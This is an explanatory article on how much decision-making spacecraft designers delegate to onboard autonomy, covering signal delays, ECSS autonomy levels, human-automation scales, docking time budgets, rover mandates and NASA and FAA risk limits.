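# Human Control and Machine Autonomy in Spaceflight: How Much Decision-Making Can Safely Be Delegated

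## How spacecraft are controlled and what autonomy means

People operate most spacecraft by radio. Controllers on Earth send commands, and the spacecraft sends back measurements of its own condition, called telemetry. Between commands, onboard computers run the spacecraft, keeping the solar panels pointed at the Sun and the antenna at Earth, and firing the engines at the scheduled second. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make specified kinds of decisions without asking first. Engineers have to decide in advance how much to delegate, because distance and geometry guarantee that a spacecraft will sometimes have to act when nobody on Earth can answer.

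### The control loop and its layers

Hera, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe sent towards the double asteroid Didymos, is a convenient example because its designers divided the work between ground and spacecraft in several ways at once.

Everything Hera does relies on a four-step loop. Cameras and other sensors take measurements (sense). Software turns them into a best guess of where the probe is and which way it points (estimate), compares that guess with the plan to work out a correction (decide), and sends the correction to the hardware (act). The loop then repeats, because no thruster or wheel carries out a command exactly. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) uses r for the desired outcome, x for the actual state, y for the estimate from the sensors and e for the error, so that in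 the simplest case e = r − y.

Suppose the camera should point at the middle of the asteroid, so that r is 0 degrees, and the latest images show its axis half a degree to the left (an invented figure). The controller speeds up a reaction wheel, a motor-driven flywheel inside the hull, and the hull turns the opposite way because total angular momentum is conserved. A moment later the images show an offset of 0.1 degrees, and the next correction is smaller. Throughout, the software steers on y because it has no access to x. If one side of the asteroid is in shadow and the software mistakes the middle of the lit part for the middle of the asteroid, the loop will settle on the wrong spot even though every component is working.

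Loops of this kind are nested. In the architecture that Hobbs and colleagues outline, a human operator states an intent at the top. A mission planner, traditionally a person, picks the tasks to satisfy it, and a task layer then requests routes. A path planner supplies waypoints, which a trajectory layer converts into commanded positions and attitudes (the directions the craft should face), and low-level control turns those into thrust and wheel speeds. Reports pass back up, from accelerations and tracking errors at the bottom to an assessment of whether the mission is still feasible. A layer runs open-loop if it does not use the vehicle's current state, as when it commands a burn of fixed length.

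There is no canonical number of layers. Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, makes do with three: a slow supervisory layer that works with simplified models, a faster one that computes trajectories, and a bottom layer that stabilises the vehicle and follows them. (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control. Casasco heads the ESA section that deals with its architecture.)

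On Hera, people decide to take a mosaic of the asteroid, and the on-board guidance steps the camera through a grid of images around the asteroid's estimated centre. People also compute the main velocity changes, which the software corrects using the probe's own navigation so that small errors do not grow into large ones. For stretches of the flight with strong disturbances, ESA added extra manoeuvres with a planned size of zero. Ground controllers approve the slot for each one, and the software calculates the size of the manoeuvre.

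Hardly anyone objects to leaving the lowest layer of control to a computer, since nobody could set wheel speeds by hand from another planet, but people disagree about the higher layers.

### When the ground cannot answer

Casasco gives the condition under which engineers first moved decisions on board: the loop through the ground takes longer than the situation allows. Let t be the time left before a decision has to take effect, d the signal's travel time one way, h the time people need to understand the telemetry and agree on a reply, and w any wait for a working radio link. The ground can take the decision only if

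2d + h + w < t.

For Mars, d alone can be decisive. NASA's *Space Communications* puts the delay at four minutes when the planets are closest, about 35 million miles apart, and around 24 minutes when they are farthest, about 250 million miles apart. Both figures are rounded up generously. At the speed of light, 186,000 miles per second, a signal covers those distances in 3.1 and 22.4 minutes. McBrayer, Chai and Judd's *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* also finds a maximum of about 22 minutes on its reference trajectories.

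The rounding matters for the best-known argument in this area. A descent through the Martian atmosphere takes about seven minutes, which engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory call the "seven minutes of terror" (WRVO Public Media, 2012). On NASA's figures, the shortest round trip for a signal is 2 × 4 = 8 minutes, so the reply to a signal sent from the top of the atmosphere would arrive a minute after touchdown. Firstpost's *Travelling to Mars may not be the hardest part for humans* (2020) describes an animation by the planetary scientist James O'Donoghue in which a signal travelling at the speed of light crosses in 3 minutes 2 seconds. The round trip would then take 6 minutes 4 seconds, and the reply would arrive 56 seconds before the end of a seven-minute descent.

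On the most favourable day, the speed of light does not quite rule out help from Earth, but the time controllers need to respond, h, does. They would have 56 seconds to receive the data, understand them, agree on a command and transmit it. If they used all 56, the command would arrive as the lander touched the ground. Even on that day, they could not help with a problem that arose after the first minute of the descent.

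Real landings are much harder to control from Earth. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012, a signal took almost 14 minutes to travel one way, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), so a round trip took about four times as long as the descent. Because of this delay, operators keep two clocks, and ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains that one records when something happens at Mars and the other when the news reaches Earth. When Earth received the signal that Curiosity was entering the atmosphere, the rover had already been on the ground for about seven minutes. The direct signal carried little information. It used tones from a set of 256, each with a fixed meaning such as the opening of the parachute, and it ended when Earth sank below the Martian horizon during the descent. After that, engineers relied on the orbiter Mars Odyssey to relay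 the outcome.

Near Earth, d is almost zero and w becomes the larger term. On 6 April 2026, the Orion capsule of NASA's Artemis II mission carried four astronauts around the Moon. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* gives the greatest distance from Earth as 252,756 miles, which light covers in about 1.4 seconds. But the Moon blocked radio contact for roughly 40 minutes, starting at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time, and the capsule reached both its closest point to the Moon (7:00) and its greatest distance from Earth (7:02) during that blackout.

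Four days later, Orion lost contact for a different reason. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 10* (2026), it entered the atmosphere at 7:53 p.m. at 35 times the speed of sound, and the hot plasma around the capsule cut the link for an expected six minutes. Contact was back by 8:00, and the capsule splashed down at 8:07. Engineers had worked out beforehand when the blackout would begin and end, as The Space Review's *Opening the path to the lunar surface* reported, though Rick Henfling, the entry flight director, openly admitted that the control room was nervous. A rover that loses contact can usually stop and wait, but a capsule in mid-descent cannot, as Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* points out, so its guidance has to keep working through the blackout.

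The Sun causes the longest gaps in communication. About every 26 months it comes between Earth and Mars (a conjunction), and its charged particles garble signals that pass too near it. McBrayer and colleagues calculated that Mars will be within 2 degrees of the Sun, as seen from Earth, for 9 to 16 days during each conjunction between 2034 and 2049. A relay spacecraft well off the Earth–Sun line could route signals around the Sun, but this would add about five minutes of delay each way. Robotic missions mostly pause their activities until the conjunction ends instead.

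The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of ESA, national agencies and industry, requires uncrewed spacecraft to be able to continue normal operations without ground contact for a set number of days. Under its standard *Space segment operability* (2025), the number is typically ten, plus the length of the longest conjunction for a spacecraft in deep space. A deep-space mission whose longest conjunction lasts 16 days would typically need to manage 26 days without contact.

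Speed and workload are also reasons to delegate, along with delay and silence. ESA's planned Ramses mission will reach the asteroid Apophis shortly before it passes close to Earth, and Casasco expects manoeuvres there to follow one another too quickly for controllers to compute each one. In aerobraking, where a craft lowers its orbit by dipping repeatedly into an atmosphere, the main complaint is the workload. ESA's studies for its Venus mission EnVision found that on-board functions could run that process for seven to nine days at a time.

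### Automation, autonomy and AI

None of this requires artificial intelligence. In May 2026 Casasco presented ESA's current view on a slide that read "AUTONOMY ≠ AI" and "AUTONOMY ≠ MACHINE LEARNING".

Automation means that a machine carries out steps people fixed in advance, such as a list of commands to run at set times. Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue goals without outside control. If something unexpected happens, an automated system continues through its list, while an autonomous one chooses another way to reach its goal, within limits set by its designers. AI is a looser term than either. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) applies it to systems that perform tasks people associate with human intelligence, such as reasoning, problem solving and learning from experience. Under that definition, even a planning program that follows only rules written by an engineer can qualify. Machine learning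 is narrower and covers only software whose behaviour comes from data or training.

Rocket landings are a good example of autonomy without machine learning. The flight computer has to find a trajectory that ends on the pad and stays within the engine's limits while minimising a quantity such as fuel use. Engineers formulate this as a convex optimisation problem, or convert it to one, because a solver then cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall, and it can finish fast enough to be useful in flight. Casasco considers the concept flight-proven on NASA's Mars landers and SpaceX's rocket stages.

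A mission can also use AI without giving the spacecraft more authority. In 2026 NASA announced that a generative AI system had planned drives for its Perseverance Mars rover for the first time. Eurasia Review notes that the system ran on Earth and that engineers checked its proposed waypoints on a simulated rover before sending them to Mars. The same article adds that Artemis II flew on established flight-control systems and did not test AI in command.

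A spacecraft can be autonomous without using a neural network, and anyone who assumes it uses one will look for the wrong failures. Conventional control methods rest on mathematical models of the vehicle and come with proofs, for instance that a controller will not start to oscillate. Learned software seldom has such proofs, and Casasco lists the difficulty of explaining and verifying it among the obstacles to its use in mission-critical systems. ESA so far advises engineers to consider machine learning only where it outperforms existing methods, to combine it with those methods, and to expect the most benefit in image processing. Machine learning may also help where no good mathematical model exists.

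A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward meant to describe good behaviour. Over many runs, the training algorithm changes the program so that it becomes more likely to take actions that earn more reward.

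Almost all the effort behind a learned controller goes into training it on the ground. Hobbs and colleagues put this training at thousands to millions of simulated runs. The finished network is small, typically with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units. Even the largest network in that range has only about 1.3 million weights between its hidden layers, which a modest flight computer can handle. By the time the network is in orbit, it is also usually frozen, meaning that it no longer learns and always gives the same output for the same input.

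### Four levels of execution autonomy

ECSS defines on-board autonomy as the capability to manage normal or contingency operations for a given period without help from the ground. It sorts the execution of normal operations into four levels of autonomy. The mission examples below are not part of the standard, and some fit their levels less closely than others.

| Level | Who settles what | Example |
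|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls operations in real time; the spacecraft holds stored commands only for safety | Ramses in its first week at Apophis, while controllers check it out |
| E2 | The ground plans operations in advance; the spacecraft runs them from a stored schedule | Hera turning along an attitude profile that the ground computed |
| E3 | The spacecraft adapts its operations to events and runs stored procedures | Hera aiming its camera by its own navigation and correcting its manoeuvres |
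| E4 | The spacecraft replans its operations to meet goals | NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite detecting an eruption or a flood and rescheduling its work |

Hera appears twice because a level describes a function in a given phase, and one spacecraft may work at several levels. To communicate with Earth, Hera's guidance moves smoothly from its own pointing back to the ground's profile, going from E3 to E2 within one turn. The terms "autonomy" and "automation" also overlap. A spacecraft at E2 can operate for days without the ground, which is autonomy in ECSS's sense, but it only carries out steps that people set in advance, which is automation.

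The scale also doesn't measure how much harm an error could do. An E4 function that reorders photographs can do less damage than an E2 schedule containing a wrong engine burn. Fault handling is also separate, so a spacecraft whose normal operations are at E1 may still switch to a backup unit on its own.

A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches the machine proceed and can intervene. At E1, people are in the loop. From E2 upwards, they approve a schedule, a set of procedures or a goal, and afterwards are on the loop at most. To preserve their ability to intervene, ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off.

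A switch is useful only if the command to flip it arrives in time. Curiosity's descent to Mars took seven minutes, but its tones took almost 14 minutes to reach the engineers following the landing. The engineers could not intervene, so they were neither in the loop nor on it. They had already exercised what control they had over the descent through the software and limits they gave the spacecraft before it reached the atmosphere.

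## Choosing which decisions the machine may take

People need a method for setting these limits decision by decision before launch. A capsule can steer itself through re-entry while the crew decides when to leave orbit. A single score for the capsule's autonomy would not help anyone design either function.

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center had to decide how autonomous each function should be when they designed flight-management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned crew vehicle. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski searched the literature up to 2002 for *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*. They found many tests of how intelligent a finished system was, but no method for making this decision during design. Earlier programmes had settled the question for the whole vehicle at once. NASA left most Apollo decisions to flight controllers on the ground because computers were slow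 and the deadline for the Moon landing left no time to improve them. It did much the same for the Shuttle, largely to save money.

### Four parts of one decision

The best-known scale at the time, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, had ten steps. At step 1 the human does everything. At step 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if a human approves, at step 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at step 10 the computer ignores the human. Proud and colleagues noticed that steps 2 to 4 are about who makes the choice, while steps 5 to 9 are about how the choice is carried out.

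Sheridan himself helped to fix this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divided a task into four parts: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each part to a different degree, so a person can still make the decision when the other three parts are almost fully automatic. For example, if a piece of debris may hit a satellite, computers can track the debris and predict how closely it will pass without human involvement. They can then propose three manoeuvres to an operator, and once the operator has chosen one, the satellite can fire its thrusters on schedule without further approval.

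Proud and colleagues built a separate eight-level scale for each part of decision-making, which they labelled with the military terms observe, orient, decide and act. At level 3 of "act", the computer acts only after a human approves, which puts the human in the loop. At level 4, the human has a fixed time to veto the action. At level 6, the computer acts, tells the human and accepts an override afterwards, and at level 8 it allows no human involvement. Levels are not equivalent across the scales, so a 5 for "act" implies different costs and training from a 5 for "orient".

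Veto windows are easy to get wrong because the machine acts unless the operator objects in time. If a satellite waits 30 seconds for a veto and the operator's reply takes 60, the operator has no veto, even if the specified autonomy level includes one.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider first how a given division of work between people and machines affects people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Designers would then consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of an error. In spaceflight, the effects on people matter because they influence whether an astronaut can serve as a backup. An astronaut who has watched a hundred automatic dockings but never flown one manually is unlikely to take over well in the last ten metres.

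Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, criticizes the model in a text from the STS Roundtable. He argues that one-dimensional scales cover only cases in which more automation means less human control, and that even the four-part version implies that full automation is the goal. He quotes Sheridan, who was surprised that people took the published levels so seriously. Jamieson and Skraaning also object, writing that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, models from human-factors research were of little use in predicting how well people and machines would perform. The four parts are therefore useful for stating exactly what a machine may do, but assurance that the arrangement will work requires trials with the actual crew, controllers and software.

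### Five tests

Timing alone can determine who makes a decision, because people on the ground can make it only if 2d + h + w < t. For a hazard, t is the time from when the problem becomes detectable to the last moment when a response would still prevent harm. NASA's software engineering handbook lists such "time-to-effect" analyses among the safety evidence a project must provide.

The time people need to respond, h, grows with their workload. For *Autonomy On Orbit*, an article published by the satellite contractor Kratos, Durrett interviewed Phillip Cunio of George Mason University about "fan-out", the number of machines one operator can supervise. If ten satellites raise alarms at once and one operator needs five minutes for each, the operator finishes answering the last one after 50 minutes. Cunio suggests having enough operators for the moment when the most satellites need attention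 at short notice.

Having a crew on board almost eliminates the signal delay d, but h remains. Proud and colleagues give the example of shutting down an engine that is about to fail catastrophically, a decision that must be made in a split second. Even for routine manual flying, NASA allows the displays that pilots steer by to lag by no more than 50 milliseconds. If nobody can respond in time, the designers can delegate the decision, change the mission so that there is more time, or accept the harm.

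Reversibility comes next, because people lose little by not approving an action beforehand if they can correct any error afterwards. John Horack of Ohio State University told Durrett that a false positive is acceptable when satellites turn their telescopes towards something in the sky, but that satellites recommending military force are "a whole different story".

Who would be harmed also matters. A mission team can risk its own rover, but it has no right to risk a crew or someone else's satellite unless the crew or the satellite's owner has had a say. High stakes do not always call for a human decision. NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to be able to perform, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. It also requires that the crew be able to override higher-level automation, such as an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe.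 Because people make mistakes too, NASA's human-rating standard for spacecraft that carry people requires designs to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, including an operator in a control centre.

If a spacecraft can wait safely, the machine may need authority only to put it into that waiting state, which gives people time to decide the rest. Many spacecraft have a safe mode, a minimal state that secures power, temperature and communication while they wait for help. Whether this mode is safe depends on the hazard. A satellite in safe mode can wait for people to deal with a computer fault, but it keeps moving along its orbit towards any debris in its way.

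Finally, designers should ask whether a person would have better information than the machine. Cunio points out that satellites connect only intermittently, may lack the latest data held on Earth, and carry processors several generations behind those on the ground. Proud and colleagues give the example of a Shuttle launch in which telemetry shows that an engine will have to shut down in 20 seconds, and the software picks Morón in Spain as the emergency landing site. A flight controller knows that the failing engine will keep producing thrust for those 20 seconds and that secondary engines will then add more, so the vehicle can reach Zaragoza, a better site. The software switches to Zaragoza 20 seconds later. By contrast, Proud and colleagues expect a computer to do better than a person at designing an optimal ascent trajectory.

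### Trust and cost

A function can do well on all these tests and still not be worth automating, or its users may refuse to rely on it. Proud and colleagues therefore had designers answer 35 questions about each function. The answers produced scores for the highest level of autonomy that people would trust and the level that gave the best return on cost, and the designers used the lower of the two. If users would trust level 4 and level 6 gave the best return, the designers would build level 4, or work on increasing trust until users would accept level 6.

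The trust score needs careful interpretation because it partly reflects what people are used to. In one case, NASA replaced a velocity-based measure for emergency landing sites with a single number that users had to compare with 1. They never came to trust it, apparently because it was unfamiliar. Proud and colleagues propose raising trust through test projects and user education. Tests produce evidence about the software, but education alone could raise the permitted level of autonomy without making the software any safer. In the trial results of Proud and colleagues, decision functions scored lowest in every phase of flight, which they connect with NASA's long habit of letting humans decide. They had also not yet calibrated the score, so it could be used to rank functions but not to set the level of autonomy to design for.

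NASA later extended the tool under the name FLOAAT, and *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* applied it to the Crew Exploration Vehicle, which became Orion. Learned software remains a hard case. The original questionnaire cited neural networks as its example of a function that users would find difficult to understand. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) still treats the role of AI in crewed, high-stakes settings as unsettled.

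### Five decisions compared

The table applies the five tests to typical cases. A particular mission could reach different answers.

| Decision | Time for a human answer? | Reversible? | Who is harmed by an error | Safe waiting state? | Who is better informed | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort a docking | Often not from the ground | Yes, for some fuel and time | Both craft and any crew | Yes, after backing away | Onboard sensors | Machine may abort; people approve the next attempt |
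| Guide re-entry | No, for the ground | No | Crew, people below | No | Onboard sensors | Machine steers; crew can take over |
| Drive into unmapped terrain | Yes | Not if the rover gets stuck | The mission | Yes, stop | People, with maps and time to study images | People approve the region; machine steers within it |
| Dodge debris | Depends on the warning | Partly, for fuel | The satellite and its neighbours | No | Ground on other traffic, satellite on its own condition | Machine if the warning is late, within agreed limits |
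| Spend an emergency fuel reserve | Usually | No | The mission, or the crew | Usually | People, who know what the rest of the flight needs | People, except in emergencies named beforehand |

The docking abort is the easiest decision to delegate, because an unnecessary abort wastes fuel and requires another attempt, while a missed one can wreck two spacecraft. This argument does not extend to the decision to continue towards the target, where errors are much worse. A designer can let the machine abort on its own and still leave the decision to continue to a human.

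When debris approaches a satellite, waiting is in effect a decision to stay on course. Casasco gives short reaction time as the reason for autonomy in avoiding debris, and Cunio notes that Starlink satellites already manoeuvre by themselves.

NASA requires that astronauts be able to control a spacecraft's flight path and attitude by hand, even during re-entry, where the case for automated guidance is clearest. The only exception is the climb through the atmosphere, when structural and heating limits cancel the benefit of manual control. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), NASA and SpaceX disagree over whether the company's lunar lander meets the requirement that the crew be able to override automated systems during descent.

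The rows on terrain and fuel have the weakest support. They follow an opinion analysis in Eurasia Review, which argues that entering an area nobody has checked for hazards, using a protected reserve or doing anything irreversible may require new authorisation.

### A time budget for the last 20 metres

Suppose a spacecraft covers the last 20 m to a docking port at 0.1 m/s. It will make contact in 200 seconds, which seems like plenty of time for a controller to call off the docking.

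Some of that time is unusable, because the spacecraft needs room to brake. With a deceleration a of 0.01 m/s² (an invented but modest figure, like the others in this example), stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2a = 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 m. Meanwhile the craft travels v(2d + h + w) before a command from the ground takes effect. So controllers can prevent contact only if the problem appears at a distance x of at least

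x = v(2d + h + w) + v²/2a.

In low Earth orbit, suppose a signal takes 2 seconds to make the round trip through relay satellites, and controllers need 60 seconds to understand the problem and agree on an abort. With an open link, x = 0.1 × 62 + 0.5 = 6.7 m. If a fault appears closer than that, controllers cannot stop the docking in time. If the relay link drops out for two minutes, x rises to 18.7 m, which is almost the whole approach. Near Mars, even at its closest to Earth, the signal's round trip alone takes more than six minutes, so the ground could not stop the docking in time if a fault appeared anywhere in the last 20 m.

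This assumes that the craft keeps to its planned speed, but the faults that matter most may change it. If a thruster sticks open and pushes the craft towards the target at 0.01 m/s², the craft covers the 20 m in about 54 seconds instead of 200. Controllers who need 62 seconds are too late even if the fault starts at 20 m. The designers should therefore calculate t for the fastest credible failure.

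They can also change the budget without changing who decides. Halving the speed reduces the distance at which controllers can no longer help from 6.7 m to about 3.2 m. A planned stop at 5 m, where the craft waits for a human "go", would let people fully assess the situation before the part of the approach they cannot interrupt. The stop uses fuel and time and does not protect against a thruster that sticks open afterwards, so the machine still needs authority to abort.

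### Writing the mandate

The results of these tests belong in a mandate, a written statement of the limits of a delegation. Eurasia Review says a mandate should specify a region or trajectory, permitted kinds of action, priorities, protected reserves, conditions for recovering from trouble, and the decisions that need fresh approval. Software must be able to check every line against data it has on board, so a mandate can include "do not drive below 40 per cent battery" but not "drive carefully".

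A mandate for one rover drive might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reach the outcrop at the end of the corridor and photograph it |
| Region | A corridor 120 m long and 10 m wide, already checked for hazards |
| Permitted actions | Drive, turn, stop, reverse along its own tracks, take images |
| Reserve | Keep the battery above 40 per cent |
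| Facts relied on | Position known to within 1 m; hazard cameras working |
| If a fact fails | Narrow the corridor as position becomes less certain; stop if the cameras fail |
| Expiry | Sunset on the second Martian day |
| Kept by people | Leaving the corridor, using the reserve, drilling |
| Record | The rule, sensor data, software version and battery level behind each choice |

Designers are most likely to leave out the row on failed facts. People approved the corridor on the assumption that the rover would have an accurate estimate of its position. If that estimate is uncertain by u metres to either side, the part of the corridor the rover can safely use is 10 − 2u metres wide. This leaves 8 m when u is 1 m and 4 m when u is 3 m. A rover 3 m wide would have to stop once u passed 3.5 m. The permitted width therefore shrinks as the rover's position becomes less certain, without anyone on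 Earth having to notice.

A rover under this mandate can also regain its permission by confirming where it is. Perseverance can now estimate its position by comparing its own images with maps made from orbit, and if such a check succeeds, the rover may continue within the original corridor. Eurasia Review adds that regaining its position does not entitle the rover to a bigger task. The expiry time keeps the rover from acting on a permission after the situation that justified it has passed. Commands that arrive after a long silence carry the same risk of being out of date.

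A returning capsule cannot respond to a failure by stopping, so its designers have to give it a simpler mode to fall back on. The Soyuz spacecraft, an example in NASA's human-rating standard, has a separate ballistic re-entry mode in case its main attitude control fails.

Mandates can also conflict. A satellite may be allowed to dodge debris but forbidden to use its fuel reserve, and then encounter debris it can avoid only by using the reserve. Unless someone has ranked the two rules beforehand, which one the satellite follows will depend on incidental details of its programming.

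### Delegating too much and too little

Giving the machine too much authority lets it act where its information is poor or its errors are permanent, but giving it too little can make the mission miss what it was sent to find. Horack's own field, the study of gamma-ray bursts, shows what broader authority can achieve. Nobody knew when or where the next burst would appear, so the Compton observatory was part of an automated network that alerted other spacecraft and estimated the burst's location. Some of those spacecraft then turned their telescopes to that location without waiting for human instructions. The follow-up observations helped show that the bursts come from far outside our galaxy.

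A simple calculation shows why the same willingness to act would be reckless elsewhere. Let q be the probability that an alarm is genuine, V the value of responding to a genuine one, and C the cost of responding to a false one. Acting on the alarm pays on average if qV > (1 − q)C, or

q > C / (C + V).

If catching a burst is worth 50 times as much as the observation that a false alarm would interrupt, a telescope should turn whenever q exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If a mistaken action does 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good, as it might when a probe burns fuel it will need later, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98 per cent. Agreeing on V and C is harder than calculating the threshold, especially when the harm could fall on people outside the mission.

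Excessive caution is also harder to notice than excessive risk. A crashed rover leads to an inquiry, but a geological event that ended while the rover waited for permission may never appear in any report. Eurasia Review recommends that tests measure missed opportunities as well as avoidable damage, which would at least make excessive caution visible. It also recommends that teams authorise certain kinds of independent action in advance, including the resources each may use.

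Experts can disagree about how much of the same function to delegate to the machine. Casasco describes two parallel ESA contracts to develop guidance for Argonaut, a planned lunar lander. One team favoured trajectories computed in advance, and the other wanted the lander to recompute its whole trajectory on board. Lunar and planetary landings today limit the choice of a new landing spot to diversions that people have allocated beforehand. ESA's priority for Argonaut is to get those basic diversions working.

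## Agreeing on acceptable risk and whose values decide

An engineer who knows how bad a false alarm would be and how valuable a genuine one would be can calculate when a spacecraft should act on a warning. But measurement cannot determine how heavily to weigh harm to a stranger, or how much danger a crew should face for a Moon landing. People have to decide both, often on behalf of others who never hear about the decision.

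### Who bears the risk

Crews face by far the largest risk per person. NASA measures it as the probability of loss of crew, which *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* defines as the probability that at least one person on board dies or is permanently disabled during a mission. NASA's contracts for the Boeing and SpaceX capsules that serve the International Space Station set the limit at 1 in 270. According to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*, that limit covers a 210-day flight, and launch and re-entry together may account for no more than 1 in 500. This leaves roughly 1 in 590 for the months in between.

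In 2018 NASA's offices did not agree on the limit for acceptable risk. The companies and the programme office worked to 1 in 270, but NASA's certification review used 1 in 150 and its chief safety officer used 1 in 200, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the offices also calculated the figure in several ways. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) concluded that the risk NASA was accepting depended on which office presented the results.

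The programme office later documented that both companies met the 1 in 270 requirement, Boeing in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. Boeing's capsule then had technical problems on its crewed test flight in 2024. One troubled flight cannot disprove a probability of 1 in 270, and confirming it from experience alone would take many hundreds of flights. NASA had agreed to document the lessons from using the figure as a safety threshold, but in August 2025 its officials told GAO that they had not yet done so.

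NASA tolerates much more risk for Moon missions. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives the thresholds for losing the crew on the first two Artemis landings as about 1 in 40 for the lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. NASA has no way to rescue a crew stranded in space or on the lunar surface. The same article puts the odds at 1 in 10 for Apollo crews and 1 in 70 for shuttle crews. The shuttle figure matches the historical record of two crews lost in 135 flights. Another common figure for the shuttle, 1 in 90, is its estimated risk around the time it retired.

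NASA has a numerical standard for the risk to its astronauts, whereas paying passengers are informed of the risk and consent to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, and under its guidance, operators should inform crew and passengers in writing that the government has not certified any launch or re-entry vehicle as safe for carrying them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Space flight participant training* (2016), a passenger's signed consent must name the vehicle and state that the passenger understands the risk and flies voluntarily. Passengers also sign a mutual waiver of claims with the FAA. The relevant part of the online federal code, eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006), was still in force in August 2026.

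The FAA does set numerical limits on the risk to people outside the vehicle, who have not signed anything. An operator may launch or start a re-entry only if the flight stays within the limits in eCFR's *Safety criteria*. These limits cover the risk of casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries.

| Who or what is exposed | Limit for each launch or re-entry |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 flights |
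| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Neighbouring operations staff, as a group | 2 expected casualties per 10,000 flights |
| Any one of those staff | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a hit by dangerous debris |
| Assets critical to the national interest | 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their function |
| Critical payloads | 1 in 10,000 chance of losing their function |

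The first row limits an average, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person counts the same as a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring a hundred. On its own, that row would also let an operator place nearly all the risk on one household under the flight path. The second row prevents this by capping each person's risk at a hundredth of the collective limit. To guard against rare disasters, a separate rule requires the operator to be able to abort the flight, show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than one expected casualty per 1,000 such failures, or convince the FAA that the vehicle is reliable enough.

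All these limits apply per flight, and nothing in the table caps the total. If operators carried out 1,000 re-entries a year, each exactly at the limit, the public could expect one casualty every ten years even if every operator followed the rule. The same limits cover the disposal of rocket stages, unless the operator aims for a broad area of ocean. But the eCFR defines "disposal" as a purposeful, controlled return, which excludes a dead stage that sinks out of orbit by itself.

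Other satellite operators have weaker protection. Launch and re-entry operators must prevent collisions with people and property in orbit, and keep leftover energy, such as pressurised fuel, from bursting a stage that stays in orbit. These duties apply to launch and re-entry, and barely cover two satellites that approach each other years later.

Taxpayers bear a financial risk. No rule limits how much they may lose, but contracts and audits protect them. NASA has committed nearly $7 billion to lunar landers and expects to spend more than $18 billion through fiscal year 2030, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. NASA OIG found that the value of SpaceX's lander contract had grown by 6 per cent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 per cent.

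### What space professionals will accept

Before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon capsule, its astronauts told reporters that they understood and accepted the risk, though they believed no single number could express it, SpaceNews reported. But a crew can accept the risk of a mission without agreeing to let a machine manage that risk.

Direct evidence on that point comes from five interviews that researchers at the Colorado School of Mines held in November 2023. Smith, Mott and Williams gave first results in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (2024) and analysed the same interviews at greater length in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, so the two papers count as one study.

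The five interviewees worked for different companies, from start-ups to large firms, and had about 5 to 25 years of experience with orbital robots, rovers or crewed missions. Most were engineers who had moved into management, and one had operated spacecraft. Each interview lasted 30 minutes to an hour. One researcher then labelled recurring ideas in the transcripts and grouped the 30 initial labels into 3 themes.

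All five valued human decisions and expected autonomy to increase. They wanted people to set the goals and to step in when something unforeseen went wrong. Several planned to start new missions with more human control and to relax it as flight data came in. But some trusted the machine more than human operators, and one feared an operator "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and burning all the propellant.

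Some interviewees described forms of human control that they considered useless or harmful. One company let people abort its system's operations because this increased trust, although the interviewee admitted that an abort at the wrong moment could raise the risk. The same interviewee said that people in the space industry are used to having humans in the loop and want to feel they can take control back, even though it "doesn't really offer anything" for safety. On another project, the designers gave astronauts tasks that did not need a human so that they would feel involved during a long mission.

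Cost mattered to interviewees as much as trust. One compared autonomy to spending $100 to save a nickel and called humans the cheapest computers. Another expected the investment in autonomy to pay off many times over, because human monitoring requires training and employing staff for events that rarely happen.

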